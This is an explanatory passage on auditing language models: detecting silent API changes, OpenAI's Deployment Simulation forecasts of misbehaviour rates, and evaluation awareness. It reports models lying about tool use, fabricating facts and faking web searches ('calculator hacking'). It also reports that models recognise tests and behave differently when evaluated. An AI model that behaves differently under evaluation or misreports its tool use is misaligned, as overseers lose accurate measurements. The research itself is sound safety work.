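Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, whose users might expect stability. None were in the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. Nobody confirmed the individual changes. Of the four providers they asked, two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. Providers can also make this tracking harder. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

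*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* extends the idea to models that return only text, using inputs for which two tokens are almost tied. At temperature τ, the chance of picking the higher-scoring of two tokens whose scores differ by Δ is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)). Raising Δ from 0 to 0.01 increases this chance from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1, but from 50% to 73% at temperature 0.01. Chauvin and colleagues find such inputs by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. On most commercial endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method was about as accurate as those that use log-probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. But it depends on a low temperature, which developers cannot set for GPT-6 while it reasons.

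Detecting a change is much easier than estimating a harm rate because the auditor can choose what to measure. Retraining usually shifts all of a model's outputs a little, so the auditor can measure any common token. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, telling a 50% rate from a 60% rate takes about 385 samples from each system, while telling a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000. The auditor also needs to know only whether two sets of numbers differ, not their true values.

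If the test detects a change, the old estimate of the harm rate may no longer apply, but the auditor cannot tell from the test whether the rate rose or fell. The estimate may also be out of date when the test detects nothing, because the test may miss the changes that matter most for safety. A prompt such as the letter "x" will never trigger a cybersecurity classifier, so a provider could loosen its filters or switch the fallback model without changing the recorded log-probabilities. The auditor should therefore include some test prompts near the filters' threshold and log which model answers them.

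## Checking forecasts against real use

Testing for changes can show that an estimate may be out of date, but not whether it was accurate in the first place. To check its accuracy, someone has to record a predicted failure rate before a model's release and count the failures among real users afterwards. Outsiders can rarely do this because they don't see users' conversations. OpenAI does see them, and in June 2026 it published a method called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened.

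### How the simulation works

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the old reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes its own reply to each message.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. A judge labels every reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, and the researchers fix it before looking at any outcomes.
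5. After the release, the same judge labels the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data. It left out company accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

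Of the 20 categories, eleven cover harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine mostly cover misleading conduct, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the forecasts for earlier models are reconstructions. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved its software and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

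### Forecast rates and observed rates

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
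| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so a true rate of 10 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. It also reports that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median is also about 1.5, but the nine largest errors were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

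Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the most common category for GPT-5.4 was about 150 times as frequent as the rarest. With a range that wide, a forecast could achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing common failures from rare ones.

A developer mostly wants to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused trouble before. The test covers nine categories of harmful content. Over three launches, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the test's six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so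 the test couldn't predict a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The simulation predicted the size of the GPT-5.4 rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories. A test of the overall difference gave a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmatory.

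The other baseline simply assumes that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The simulation was closer than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). That score gives common failures more weight, and the simulation's large misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its large success on lying about tools. Based on the published rates, the baseline's median error factor was about 1.5, the same as the simulation's, but its worst was about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

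Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in categories with large changes. It beat the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer can't identify those categories before a release, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the old rate is wrong by at least that factor. Beforehand, they could only have picked out the eight categories where the forecast differed from the old rate by that factor, and the forecast was closer to the outcome in four of them. The simulation is therefore informative, particularly about the direction of change, but a predicted jump in one category is weak evidence by itself.

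### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live system, or because users send different things to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Any gap between the rate in that replay and the rate in real use must come from differences between the replay and the live system.

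Imperfect replay was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the sampling software and the software serving the public, which they say they have since fixed. An audit can therefore produce large errors if it tests a different system from the one the public uses, even when the developer runs it on its own model with real prompts.

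In the median category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers now think replaying only the most recent conversations would have been better.

Tools are harder to replay, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the audit is meant to predict. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge then saw one real and one simulated session and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only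 access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the comparison says about probability queries

Deployment Simulation uses naive sampling, with one reply per prompt. Its results measure forecast calibration, which is how well an audit's forecasts match the deployed system's behavior. They can't show whether importance sampling or a tree of continuations gives accurate estimates of a model's own probabilities, because the method doesn't add up any token probabilities.

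Checking a forecast against real use matters just as much when the forecast comes from an exact calculation. The exact probability of calculator hacking after each replayed message would still have described the replay software, and the forecast would have been about as far off. The comparison can't reveal errors that the judge makes equally often before and after the release, since they raise or lower both rates together.

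The sample size limits how rare a behaviour the method can measure. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Some forecasts for more common behaviour still rest on very few cases. If a behaviour occurs in 2 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 contains only about four cases. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a million of them.

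The search for new kinds of failure has a similar detection limit. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour among about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers take this to rule out new kinds with rates above about 3 in 100,000, assuming that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times. Only one case supports that assumption. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it when run later on a simulated release.

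For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling over prompts. Extreme-value forecasts cover even rarer failures, but nobody has yet compared them with production rates in the same way.

### What happens after the replayed reply

The simulation replays only one reply per conversation, and any earlier replies come from the old model.

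Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only if it agreed to play a character one turn earlier. The old model agrees in 1% of conversations and the new one in 10%, and 5% of the conversations where either model agrees lead to dangerous advice. The replay keeps the old model's refusals, so the simulated rate of dangerous advice for the new model is 0.05% of conversations, while the real rate would be 0.5%.

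The evidence so far suggests this effect was modest for these models. The factor of 2.5 that would remain after a perfect replay includes any difference between the old model's conversations and the new one's. Williams and colleagues also report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and users could have very different conversations with a model that had a very different manner or new tools. Emotional reliance, which probably builds up over many turns, was three times as common as forecast. That gap may have another cause, since the researchers attribute most of their largest errors to the replay software.

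The rates are also per reply. At 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, a conversation of 20 replies would have a 0.7% chance of containing at least one case if cases were independent. The chance would be much lower if cases clustered in a few conversations.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations using GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the same production rates.

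The forecasts' average error factor rose from 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but the forecasts are too rough to settle a close comparison.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the test to five models and 19 categories. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also ran the judge without the models' hidden reasoning, because outsiders usually can't read it. The average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the judge needs to see uncertainty that the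 model left out of its answer.

Forecasts from WildChat are least accurate for failures that involve tools or long tasks, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and hardly any resemble the work of a coding agent. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors in six such categories were about 37 times those in the others. Those six are most of the misalignment categories, so this figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 unless a few very large errors dominate it.

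An outsider would probably do somewhat worse than these figures. OpenAI ran the WildChat replays through the full safety system its users get, which an API customer can't necessarily reproduce. There are no published production rates to check against for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies on WildChat, and 11 of them also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. The two rankings put those 11 in almost the same order, but both come from tests, which can agree with each other without matching real use.

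### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, in which case the test measures behaviour that users never see. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It could distort any estimate that relies on artificial prompts, which include most of the harmful requests on which auditors have tried out importance sampling and trees of continuations.

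Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as a test or not. Monitors also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might be checking or grading it.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
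|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The simulation's results are close to those from real use in all three columns, while the traditional tests' results are far from them in the first. The first column shows only what a model can tell when asked, and the clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The other two columns are closer to what matters, but they miss anything the model notices without writing it down.

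Newer models are more alert to being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December, found that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without concluding that it is being tested or acting on that conclusion. But Anthropic's own audits, which also look at the model's internal activations, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't report the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

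Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, even though one would expect them to behave better when they think someone is watching. In a November 2026 study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The model's guess about the purpose of the test seemed to matter. The success rate was 61% in runs where the model guessed correctly, but only 23% in runs where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. An auditor therefore can't just add a safety margin in one direction. The scores were still of some use, since models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure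 alignment*.

More samples don't help with any of this. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 real requests of some kind, but to only 1 in 100,000 when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of the auditor's prompts. The measured rate will be

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00011

or about a ninth of the real one. With ten million replies, the auditor would know this number to within about 6%, and the confidence interval would exclude the true rate by a wide margin. Exact probabilities would give the same 0.00011 with no random error at all. The calculation is correct for the prompts it was given, because the model really does behave that way on them. Importance sampling reweights replies to those same prompts, and a tree puts bounds on the same quantity, so neither can detect the problem.

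The auditor could instead look only at runs where the model showed no sign of recognising a test. In the example, this would give the right rate, but only if recognition always leaves a trace and the prompts the model doesn't recognise as tests are otherwise like the rest, and neither assumption is safe. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, in Anthropic's view, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

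More realistic prompts address the error directly, and Anthropic now builds some of its tests from real internal transcripts. But realistic prompts become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI acknowledges that Deployment Simulation has this problem too, because an inconsistency in a simulated tool's response can reveal the test to the model. The reassuring figures in the table come from GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats, so auditors need to measure them again for each new model, and separately for work with tools.
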